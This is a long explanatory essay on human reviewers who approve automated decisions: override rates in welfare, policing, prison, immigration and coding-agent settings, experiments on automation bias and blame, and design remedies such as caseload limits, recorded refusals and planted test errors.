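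The published percentages are consistent with each other if about 11% of the prisoners reoffended. Out of 1,000 prisoners, 110 would then reoffend, and the program would have rated 85 of them medium or high. It would have given the same rating to about 383 of the 890 who did not reoffend. In hindsight, 408 ratings would be wrong, with 383 too high and 25 too low. Validators who change 5% of ratings would change 50, so even if every change were right, they would correct only about 12% of the errors.

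The validators should not necessarily have changed the other 358. In the same example, about 18% of prisoners with a medium or high rating reoffend, compared with about 5% of those with a low one. The rating separates the groups reasonably well, but a validator can't know which prisoners in the riskier group won't reoffend. If she approves a medium rating for someone who never reoffends, her decision may still have been sensible on the evidence she had.

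Carlos Castillo Ocaranza, who has studied the tool, describes it as comparable in accuracy to human experts and says that prison officials regard it well. This supports the view that validators agree with 95% of its ratings because the ratings are sound. But he also finds the tool more lenient than experts, who would presumably have been stricter in some cases if judging on their own. If they now agree with nearly every rating, the tool may be changing their judgement. A trial in which validators recorded their own assessment before seeing the tool's could measure how often this happens.

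Catalonia still uses RisCanvi. Its justice department commissioned an external audit in 2023, which found "robust predictive capacity", according to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment*. Officials claim a success rate of 75% to 80%, which would still leave validators with many mistaken ratings. AlgorithmWatch notes that judges treat the prison administration, rather than the algorithm, as the decision-maker. Staff who agree with a rating therefore help make it the administration's decision, and a prisoner has little chance of appealing against the program itself.

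### Immigration officers at the Home Office

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend which case an immigration officer should consider next and for what action. The officer accepts or rejects the recommendation. The Home Office says in the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024) that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. To start an action after accepting the recommendation, the officer must also enter it in the main casework system.

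The notice gives no override rate. The ICO accepted the Home Office's description when deciding whether the department could withhold parts of the user guides, and did not examine how officers behave in practice. The Home Office says it checks a random sample from its rules every year, so it may hold some of the error data an outsider would need.

Rejecting a recommendation takes more work than accepting it. Privacy International, a campaign group that obtained the guides, reports that officers must explain a rejection but not an acceptance. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group adds that officers face demanding targets and backlogs. This is compatible with the Home Office's statement, since a department can leave officers free to accept or reject recommendations and still expect them to finish a certain number of cases.

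The missing explanation can also hurt the officer. If a migrant later complains about an action the officer accepted, the file may contain nothing to show that the officer thought about it. A Privacy International statement on behalf of people who represent affected migrants says that officials sometimes accept recommendations without recording reasons. It also says the Home Office uses IPIC in decisions about people in immigration detention. The Home Office maintains that IPIC only sets priorities and does not recommend whether to grant bail or refuse an application.

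In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which the Home Office uses to review electronic monitoring (*Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*). Computer Weekly reports that the 94-page submission accuses the Home Office of using "design nudges" to encourage officials to accept the tools' recommendations. The Home Office could test this by changing the form and comparing the number of rejections before and after. For example, it could spend three months requiring a short reason for both accepting and rejecting a recommendation.

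### Workers who often disagree

Override rates are not always low. Since 2016, a program has scored reports of possible neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and the child welfare workers who take the calls decide whether to send an investigator. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that these workers disagreed with the program about a third of the time.

Some of those disagreements can be judged because a software fault gave some families incorrect scores for a period, without the workers knowing. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The workers had heard the caller's allegations and could look up the family's history, so they had grounds for doubt independent of the score. Researchers led by Anna Kawakami observed and interviewed workers at the agency, and their interviews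 still showed organisational pressure over how to use the tool, so frequent disagreement doesn't prove that workers could refuse without consequences.

Frequent overriding can also be careless. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and a 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of safety alerts. Karen Nanji and colleagues later examined 157,483 alerts at outpatient clinics and found that doctors overrode about 53% of them. The researchers judged only about half of the overrides they checked to be appropriate. Dismissing an alert takes a doctor less work than following it, while in the Home Office tool accepting is quicker. Both records are consistent with people choosing the option that takes less effort.

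### Programmers who approve AI's work

AI coding agents usually ask a programmer for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic, which makes the agent Claude Code, reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these requests. Most of these users can easily refuse, since they don't need a supervisor's permission and can tell the agent to do something else. So approval rates can be high even when signers face no threat for refusing. The rate alone doesn't show how much users missed, because that depends on how many requests were harmful.

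An earlier Anthropic study of Claude Code found that new users let the agent proceed without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. An override rate based only on permission requests would leave out those interruptions. Anthropic has since introduced a mode in which a separate program decides many of the requests, which shifts the user's role further from approving actions to monitoring them.

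At work, the person who approves AI-written code may not be the one who asked for it. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon, after several outages in its retail business, would require junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon disputed parts of the report, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. If Amazon is right, the outages are weak evidence that AI-written code needed an extra approval.

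A senior engineer is in a better position than the benefits officer because she can read code and usually has the authority to send it back. Whether she has time depends on how many changes arrive, and the reports did not give that number or her rejection rate. Figures from elsewhere suggest the work is growing. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers in 2025. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more code changes and spent 91% more time on reviews. These figures compare different teams, so AI may not have caused all of either difference.

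Sonar surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a report published in 2026. Of these, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Sonar sells code-checking tools, so it benefits commercially from such a finding. The survey also doesn't show whether the other developers were short of time or judged some changes too trivial to check, and an employer who wanted to blame one of them for a fault would need to know which.

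### What is known about the five tests

These records show whether workers had the authority and a button to refuse more clearly than they show what happened to workers who did. Polish clerks feared repercussions, but the published figures don't track whether supervisors punished clerks who overrode the computer. For VioGén, RisCanvi and IPIC, nobody has published a comparison of how managers treated staff who often refused and staff who rarely did. Insurers and law firms have produced better records of review time, mostly because of leaks or lawsuits.

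| System | Share overruled | Tests with some evidence | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish profiling | Under 1% at first, under 4% later | All five: advisers could change the category, but had little time, found the results hard to assess, and feared or faced objections from managers | Minutes per case, and what happened to advisers who overrode |
| VioGén | About 5%, all increases | Authority and an available "no", but apparently only to raise a rating | Information, time and the cost of raising a score |
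| RisCanvi | 5% or less, by an official's estimate | Information and authority: staff interview prisoners and need not agree with the program | Time per file and the cost of disagreeing |
| IPIC | Not disclosed in the 2024 notice | Authority and an available "no"; a small cost in extra work | Information, time and any cost beyond writing an explanation |
| Allegheny County | About a third | Information, authority and an available "no"; some pressure over use of the tool | Time per call and the consequences for individual workers |
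| Claude Code | 7% of permission requests | Authority, an available "no" and, for people working for themselves, a low cost | Time per request, and whether users understood what they approved |
| Amazon's reported rule | Not reported | Authority and an available "no", if the rule works as reported | Information, time and the cost of delaying a colleague's change |

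## Experiments on refusing wrong outputs and on who is blamed

The override rates of Polish job centre clerks and Spanish police officers are hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly which outputs were wrong. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves. They can also give every reviewer the right information and a working way to refuse, then count how many errors she approves anyway.

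### Wrong prompts and wrong suggestions

Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who flew simulated flights. They had to keep a symbol on a moving target, watch four gauges and press a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that prompted them when an event needed a response and indicated what to do. The aid gave no prompt for 6 of the 100 events and a wrong prompt for another 6. The experimenters had told these students that the aid could be mistaken but that the other instruments never were.

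On average, the students followed 3.92 of the 6 wrong prompts. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none. They also missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 events for which the aid gave no prompt, compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid. They relied on the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

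Students with the aid still responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it, so a manager looking only at total scores would have missed the problem. An organisation can therefore get better results from a new system while its reviewers become worse at catching the errors that remain.

Skitka's group also tested pairs of students, and a pair made about as many of these errors as one student working alone. This casts doubt on procedures like Uber's, which required two employees to agree before the company deactivated a driver.

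Professionals make the same kind of mistake. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

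Part of that gap may exist because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. The researchers also made 30% of the later suggestions wrong, and a hospital would probably stop using a product with that error rate. The result still matters for negligence, which compares a person with others in her position. If very experienced radiologists are wrong more than half the time after a bad suggestion, it is hard to call one of them unusually careless for making the same mistake. A claimant could still argue that the whole profession checks too little.

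Bauer cites a study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the errors, not the rate at which clinicians accepted wrong advice. If AI help reduced the total from 100 errors to 40, automation bias would explain about 18 of the 40, and patients would still be better off.

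More recent studies have used real products. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial program and once without, at least four weeks apart. In half the cases, the program marked at least one aneurysm that wasn't there. These false marks made the radiologists more inclined to suspect an aneurysm.

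In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or other sources. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The study used GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Later models make fewer mistakes, so reviewers also get less practice at spotting them.

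### Accountability and time

Supporters of liability expect people to check more carefully if they will have to answer for the result. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using a similar flight task. They told some students that they would be held accountable, and varied what they would be accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors with the aid. Accountability for other parts of the task, such as speed, did not bring the same improvement.

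The benefits officer with a quota of 400 cases is in effect accountable for speed every day, but for accuracy only when a claimant complains. This evidence suggests that telling her she is responsible for her approvals won't make her much more careful unless her agency also changes what her supervisor measures.

Accountability had less effect on trained pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, tested airline pilots in simulated flights and found that imposing accountability did not significantly change their performance. Pilots already answer for their flying throughout their careers, so an experimenter's instructions may have added little. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. Feeling responsible may have made them careful, or careful pilots may be more likely to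 say they feel responsible.

In a simulated combat task, 52 students identified targets with an automated aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports that students with the less accurate aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters had made accountable. Accountability therefore helped more with the less reliable aid.

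None of these experimenters threatened anyone's job or savings. Having to explain her choices to a researcher is a much milder consequence for a student than a lawsuit, so the results are weak evidence on whether £50,000 of liability works better than £5,000. Students in the flight experiment described in Skitka's report also had accurate gauges to check, while an officer who can't open the wage records has no equivalent, however accountable she feels.

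There is less evidence on time pressure. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article on AI and medical injuries, says that heavy workloads, complex tasks and time limits all make automation bias more likely. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues gave people between 10 and 25 seconds to predict students' grades while they could see an AI's prediction. When the AI's prediction was wrong, people with more time were more likely to adjust their answers far enough away from it.

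This supports giving signers more time, but it doesn't identify a safe minimum. Fifteen extra seconds may be enough to reconsider a grade when all the facts are on one screen. The officer needs 12 minutes because she has to find and compare records, and 78 seconds instead of 63 would not be enough for that.

### The drone experiment

In most of these experiments, people could ignore the computer whenever they liked. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens to people's sense of responsibility when software takes some of their options away. The researchers analysed the answers of 274 people recruited online, after excluding six others.

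Each participant supervised an autonomous delivery drone in ten 40-second videos. Thirty seconds into each video, a sound warned of a danger such as strong wind, a low battery or trees ahead, and the screen highlighted the relevant readings. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. The participant had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

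The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One group could select any of the six actions. For the other three groups, a simulated AI greyed out all but four, two or one. In each of the first nine rounds, only one action would save the drone, and the AI left that action available, so people with a single selectable action couldn't choose a wrong one. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

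Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and had understood it less well. The other three groups did not differ significantly, so a second option was enough to make participants feel more responsible.

Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of options, so people who felt less responsible did not shift their share to the developer. They did not have to, because they rated each party separately and the ratings did not need to add up to a fixed total. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the AI system's responsibility did not change either, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one option and six. The researchers acknowledge that they did not ask about the organisation that used the drone.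 In a workplace, that organisation would probably have decided how much choice the supervisor got.

No participant could have prevented the crash in the last round of Faas and colleagues' experiment, but those with six useless options felt more responsible than those with one. This suggests that people can feel responsible after making a choice that changes nothing. An employer could exploit this by adding a button that has no effect, such as the benefits officer's "approve with comment". The researchers warn designers against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that oversight built on them shouldn't satisfy laws such as the EU AI Act.

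Participants rarely rejected every action. They did so 22 times with one selectable action, 11 times with two, 6 times with four and 11 times with six, out of 700 decisions in each group. These add up to 50 of 2,800 decisions, or 1.8%, but the discussion section gives the total as 44. The 2,800 decisions also match the 280 people recruited, but the researchers analysed the answers of only 274, who would have made 2,740 decisions.

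In the first nine rounds the AI always offered the right action, and rejecting everything could not save the drone in any round, so it was sensible never to use the "no" option. The results therefore do not show that people do whatever software tells them. People with one selectable action rejected it in 3.1% of decisions, about twice as often as people with two, perhaps because rejection was their only alternative. An experiment on refusal would need rounds in which the only available action is wrong and rejecting it prevents the crash.

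The group with one option also chose correctly more often and decided faster, as expected, since the computer had already removed every wrong answer. But *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, found that this group felt less autonomous and considered the task less meaningful. Both gaps grew over the ten rounds. Among people who had at least two options, those who felt more autonomous also chose correctly more often, though doing well may have made them feel more in control.

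The ratings measure how responsible participants felt, not whether they deserved blame or whether anyone else would have blamed them. Participants were also asked how far they were to blame and how much punishment they deserved, but the paper doesn't report their answers.

### How outsiders divide the blame

Elish based her account of the moral crumple zone on real accidents, which differ in many ways at once. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues tested a related idea with invented accidents. They asked people to consider cases in which a car with two drivers killed a pedestrian. One driver was in charge and the other could take over, and each could be a human or a machine.

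When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have. The benefits case resembles the second situation, because the program miscalculated the debt and the officer failed to stop it. If people judge benefits cases as they judge driving cases, they will blame the program less because the officer was also involved.

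That is weaker than saying that people always blame the human. It also doesn't settle whether people would blame a signer who had no way to refuse, because the human in these stories could have acted and didn't. Readers told that a driver didn't brake will reasonably assume that the brake worked.

Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley studied a situation closer to the signer's in *Identification, Situational Constraint, and Social Cognition* (2006), though it didn't involve computers. In one of their stories, hijackers order a man to shoot his friend, who has been having an affair with the man's wife. The researchers varied how much pressure the man was under and whether he wanted to shoot. Participants held him more responsible if he wanted to do it, even when he had no alternative.

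These answers match Frankfurt's view that a person's reasons matter even if she had no choice. They also suggest that outsiders would judge a signer partly by her apparent attitude, which an approval log doesn't record. An officer who returned cases until her supervisor stopped her might get more sympathy than one who seemed content to approve them, although neither could have stopped tonight's letter.

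Few experiments appear to vary a signer's ability to refuse an automated output and then ask outsiders to judge her. Faas and colleagues varied the number of options but asked participants to judge themselves. Awad and colleagues asked outsiders about shared control but did not make intervention impossible. The best-developed research on how outsiders assign blame concerns doctors, who usually can refuse.

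### Mock jurors and a chemotherapy dose

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, surveyed a representative sample of American adults in March 2020. Of the 2,060 people who finished, they analysed the answers of 1,356 and excluded the rest, mostly for failing questions that checked whether they understood the story. The main results were similar when everyone was included.

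Each participant read one of four versions of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard dose of 4,500 mg. Her doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and in every version the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision. A higher score meant less reason to hold the doctor liable.

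| AI's recommendation | Doctor accepted it | Doctor rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | 5.77 | 3.87 |
| Non-standard dose | 5.09 | 4.55 |

A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had recommended something else. For the non-standard dose, the scores were 5.09 and 3.87. In both cases, going against the AI lowered the score by 1.22 points. Giving the non-standard dose instead of the standard one lowered it by less, 0.68 points, whether or not the doctor followed the AI.

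Participants in Tobia and colleagues' study considered it somewhat more reasonable for doctors to follow unusual advice from a computer than to reject it, although legal scholars had warned that following it would increase doctors' risk of liability. They gave similar answers when asked whether most doctors would have made the same decision. The researchers therefore predict that the legal incentive to accept AI advice will grow as its use becomes more common.

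The safest choice was to give standard treatment when the computer recommended it. The equivalent for a signer is to approve a case that looks ordinary. If she rejects one and turns out to be wrong, she has gone against both the system and usual practice.

### Mock jurors and a missed brain bleed

Researchers led by Michael Bernstein had more than 1,300 people consider two lawsuits against radiologists, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, the radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest.

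In the brain case, the radiologist missed the same bleed in every version of the story. About 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story mentioned no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. Disagreeing with a correct AI hurt the defence much more than sharing an AI's mistake helped it.

Some participants were told how often the AI wrongly declared a scan clear. When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, a third of these participants sided with the patient, compared with half of those who weren't told. Bernstein thinks that without this information, people may assume that AI gets everything right.

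The team then varied when the radiologist read the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports on this study, which had 282 participants and appeared in *Nature Health* in March 2026. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it as abnormal, and missed the bleeding. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the AI's result, and missed the bleeding each time.

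Nearly 75% of participants found that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed in the duty of care, but only 53% said so about the radiologist who read it twice. The second reading did not help the patient. According to AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), the patient in the story was already bleeding and received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse and caused permanent injury.

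These participants seem to have given credit for a more careful process even though it failed, but a majority (53%) still sided against the radiologist. Judging care by the process is reasonable, but reading every scan twice takes more time. A hospital that adopts the procedure without giving its radiologists that time may get two hurried readings and a file that looks better in court.

### Why a correct warning hurts the person who ignored it

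Following the AI clearly helped the doctor in the dose study but made only a small difference in part of the radiology studies. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Tobia and colleagues compared doctors who accepted an AI's advice with doctors who rejected it, and every doctor had an AI. The Brown team also included a radiologist without one. Agreeing with an AI can carry much less risk of blame than disagreeing with it, but only slightly less than having no AI.

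A correct warning also changes what the doctor knew. An alert gives a radiologist a reason to look harder for a faint bleed, which they may not have had otherwise. Knowledge is one of the two usual conditions for responsibility, so jurors are not irrational to judge a radiologist who misses the bleed more harshly if they had just seen an alert.

Jurors can still give the AI's warning too much weight, because they learn about it after they know how the case ended. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* calls this hindsight bias and quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that even lay jurors can see an abnormality on an image once someone points it out. They then find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. If an AI marked the right spot before the injury, the abnormality seems even more obvious.

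Jurors also see only one alert, and it was correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital scans 10,000 patients and 200 of them have a bleed. The AI flags 180 of the bleeds, but it also flags 5% of the 9,800 healthy scans, which adds 490 false alerts. A radiologist who treated all 670 alerts as emergencies would be wrong about 73% of the time. A juror who hears about only one of the 180 correct alerts may think that any sensible person would have acted on it.

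The pattern gives doctors a reason to agree with the AI even when they doubt it. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the 2026 study, told Penn State that if a radiologist disagrees with AI and turns out to be wrong, that will be used against her. He expects this to lead to more follow-up scans and tests, with patients and everyone who pays for health care bearing the cost.

Whether agreeing really is safer depends on how likely each choice is to cause harm, as Tobia and colleagues point out. The chance of being held liable is

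chance that the decision causes harm × chance of being held liable if it does.

Suppose a doctor is confident that the AI is wrong and estimates a 20% chance of harm if she follows its advice and a 2% chance if she rejects it. If harm occurs, jurors would hold her liable in 40% of cases where she followed the advice and in 70% of cases where she rejected it. Her risk of being held liable is therefore 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% if she follows the advice and 0.02 × 0.70 = 1.4% if she rejects it. Rejecting it is much safer for her, even though jurors are more lenient towards doctors who follow the AI.

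Now suppose she can't evaluate the output and knows only that the system is usually right. She might estimate a 2% chance of harm from following it and 4% from rejecting it. Her risks become 0.8% and 2.8%, so she should follow it. The jurors' attitude to AI strengthens the case for approval most when the signer has the least information. These numbers are also invented, but they show why a doctor can't decide what to do from mock verdicts alone.

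### Courts, employers and careers

The mock jurors gave an opinion after reading a short account of a case, whereas real jurors would hear expert witnesses from both sides, take instructions from a judge and argue with one another. A good expert might explain false alarms and so remove much of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI, or might persuade the jury that no competent radiologist would have ignored the AI.

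Most medical claims also settle before trial, but the answers are still useful to lawyers because both sides base their offers partly on what they think a jury would do. The answers are a poorer guide to countries where jurors don't decide, such as England, where a judge normally hears a clinical negligence claim alone. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) examines the question for legal systems in which court-appointed experts determine liability, which the American research had left open.

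The lawsuits in the radiology studies were against a radiologist. In a real case, the patient's lawyer might also sue the hospital that set the workload or the company that sold the program, and a jury might then divide the blame. In the mortgage and debt collection cases, most of the penalties fell on companies and the people who ran them. The radiology studies couldn't reproduce that outcome because their questions covered only one doctor's liability.

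An employer investigating a mistake is also less neutral than a mock juror. It may have chosen the system, set the quota and written the policy that the signer broke, and it may have a budget to defend and a contract with the vendor. Researchers could give human resources managers the officer's file and tell only some of them that she had 63 seconds a case. That would show whether managers take workload into account when they recommend a warning, though not whether they would do so if the quota were their own.

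Refusal is also unusually safe in the experiments on automation bias. A student who rejects a wrong prompt doesn't fall behind on a quota, annoy a supervisor or risk her contract, and she is done with the system by the end of the day. The officer faces the same queue the next morning. If she has seen a colleague lose a contract for returning too many cases, she may approve a debt that she believes is wrong. Experiments in which participants can safely refuse would not detect this behavior, which is distinct from automation bias.

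## Sign-off designs that restore refusal or move the liability

An agency that wants to treat the benefits officer fairly can change her job so that she can refuse, or stop holding her liable for decisions she can't examine. Researchers have tested few of these changes on people who approve automated decisions. Much of the evidence comes from medical laboratories, airports and other workplaces where people check large numbers of items.

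### Limits on the caseload

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills", American laboratories that gave technicians an incentive to rush through cervical cancer screening slides. Some laboratories paid technicians by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Congress passed a law on laboratories in 1988.

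The resulting rules, in the eCFR, limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. That allows 4.8 minutes a slide, and someone who screens for only four hours may examine 50. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each screener, based partly on a recheck of 10% of the slides she called negative, and reassess it every six months. Laboratories may not use the 100 slides as a performance target. If a screener exceeds her limit, the laboratory must have all her slides from that day re-examined, so her employer bears the cost.

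Two studies support having a limit. In each, three screeners used a device that picks out parts of the slide for a person to look at, and gradually increased their output. Elsheikh (2012) presented a professional task force's recommendations, which drew on such research. In a later article, Elsheikh reports that in both studies, screeners who exceeded 100 slides a day spent less time on each part, examined fewer whole slides and missed more abnormalities. In one study, the share of cases they reported as abnormal fell from 10.4% to 8.3%. The share of abnormal cases they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, although with so few screeners that increase could have been due to chance.

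The right limit is harder to determine. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist, told Paxton that the American numbers had no scientific backing. PathologyOutlines, an online reference work, lists daily limits of 80 slides in Canada, 70 in Australia and 32 in the UK. Elsheikh's task force recommended an average of no more than 70 a day for device-assisted screening, with at most seven hours at the microscope and compulsory breaks. A New York proposal, Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* (2026), would allow 80 gynecologic slides.

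A maximum can also turn into a quota. Robert Bredt, who inspects laboratories, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had a personal limit equal to the legal maximum. He told Paxton that he had never known a laboratory to catch its own breach, because laboratories' forms made the hours hard to check.

Technology puts further pressure on the limit. The first of these devices came with a limit of 200 slides a day. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* (2026) describes a newer system that assembles a gallery of cells for people to review, when laboratories are short of staff and have tight deadlines. An employer can use the time saved to have people review each case more carefully or to assign them more cases.

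The benefits office would start from its own measurement of 12 minutes a case, which gives a limit of 35 cases a day. It should time the whole task, including opening records and writing up the result. When researchers timed cervical screeners, nearly all cases of the quickest type took longer than the 2.4 minutes implied by the American limit, and about 60% of the time went on work away from the microscope. The drawback is the payroll, since reviewing all 400 cases properly would take twelve officers.

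### A recorded "no"

An officer with time to examine a case still needs a way to record that she doesn't accept it. Her screen could offer "disputed" for cases she has examined and doubts, and "not reviewed" for cases she couldn't examine. Choosing either should stop the letter and send the case to someone who can resolve it by a fixed date. Horizon gave subpostmasters no way to dispute a figure on screen, and disputing it by phone often didn't stop the Post Office from demanding the money.

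Many designs leave out the option to abandon a task without correcting it. Chiodo and colleagues looked at a published set of ten patterns for combining people and machines. Three involve a person while the system is in use, and none of those three offers this option, so the person has to be as good at the task as the machine. The benefits officer may be able to see that a debt looks wrong without being able to calculate the right one. Cervical screeners don't have this problem, because they can report a slide as "unsatisfactory" if nobody could interpret it, and their laboratory must count those slides every year.

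If the officer disputes a decision to grant a benefit, the claimant may go without money while the case waits. A "disputed" pile with no deadline would only move the backlog, and officers might use it for any case that looked difficult. Managers therefore need to check a sample of the disputed cases as well as the approved ones.

### Making refusal as easy as approval

At the Home Office, an immigration officer must give a reason for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one. An agency could require a reason in both cases, or in neither. At 20 seconds each, explaining her 400 decisions would take the benefits officer 133 minutes, nearly a third of her day, and she would probably paste the same sentence into most of them.

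It would be more useful to count the time that refusing takes. American laboratories do something like this with device-assisted slides. If a screener looks only at the parts the device selected and finds nothing, the slide counts as half a slide toward her daily limit. If something looks abnormal and she examines the whole slide, it counts as one and a half. At 4.8 minutes a slide, that allows her 7.2 minutes.

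According to Paxton, some people in the field think that counting a slide as one and a half is too much, because the screener has already formed an impression of it and finding something reduces the number of slides she can screen. That complaint makes sense if her employer judges her by how many slides she finishes, but if she has a real cap and no target, the larger count protects her. The benefits agency could likewise credit each returned case with 12 minutes, so that an officer who returned ten would have two hours less of other work. Some officers might return cases just to earn the credit, which is another reason to check a sample of refusals.

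### Judging before seeing the answer

The officer could also record her own view before the program shows its result. She couldn't recalculate every debt, but she could answer a few questions about the records, such as whether any payment was a one-off. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a person can answer 20 yes-or-no questions much more easily than choose among the million or so possible combinations of answers. A "yes" to the one-off payment question would have exposed the redundancy error before the program produced its figure of £1,840.

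Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this approach and others in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In the study, 199 people chose changes to meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing its suggestion, and others had to wait for it or ask for it. Taken together, these designs led people to follow wrong suggestions less often than simply showing them a suggestion and an explanation did. But people tended to least like the designs that helped most. That matters more at work, where staff who dislike a step will look for a way to click past it.

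The record could also be used against her. If she writes that a debt looks doubtful, then approves it after seeing the program's precise figure, and the debt turns out to be wrong, the file shows that she had doubts. In the mock-jury research on radiologists, jurors were less likely to find fault when the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, but those radiologists had missed the bleed both times. An agency that asks for a first judgement should treat a change of mind as normal unless something else suggests carelessness.

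### Planted errors

An agency can plant mistakes to test whether its reviewers notice them. Airports already do this with software that adds the image of a gun or a bomb to the X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener it was a test.

Planted errors also give people practice at finding something rare. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A benefits officer whose program is wrong 2% of the time is much closer to the 1% case.

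Suppose the agency plants two wrong debts among the 35 cases an officer reviews each day. After 20 working days she has seen 40 planted debts and caught 32, or 80%. With so few cases, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 65% and 90%, so the result is a poor basis for ranking her against a colleague who caught 29. Reviewing the planted debts also takes about 6% of her reviewing time, and the agency must make sure none of them reaches a claimant.

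Test cases can also be too easy. American cervical screeners take exams using slides with known answers. Moriarty told Paxton that people had got better at taking the test, but she saw little evidence that work in their laboratories had improved. The examiners chose the clearest slides because a fair test needs answers that experts agree on. Planted debts would have to resemble the program's actual mistakes, including the ones that look ordinary on screen.

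If nobody catches the planted errors, the agency should suspect the screen or the quota first. Using the results mainly to discipline officers would give them another reason to fear the system without helping them examine it.

### Protection for people who refuse

An employer can promise not to punish refusals made in good faith, but a law is harder to withdraw. In the United States, a railway may not dismiss or discipline an employee responsible for inspecting track or equipment because she refuses to authorise its use when she believes it is dangerous. The benefits officer lacks similar protection. The railway employee is protected only if she acts in good faith, has no reasonable alternative and faces a danger that a reasonable person would consider imminent and serious. A law with the same conditions would not protect an officer who refused to approve a doubtful debt.

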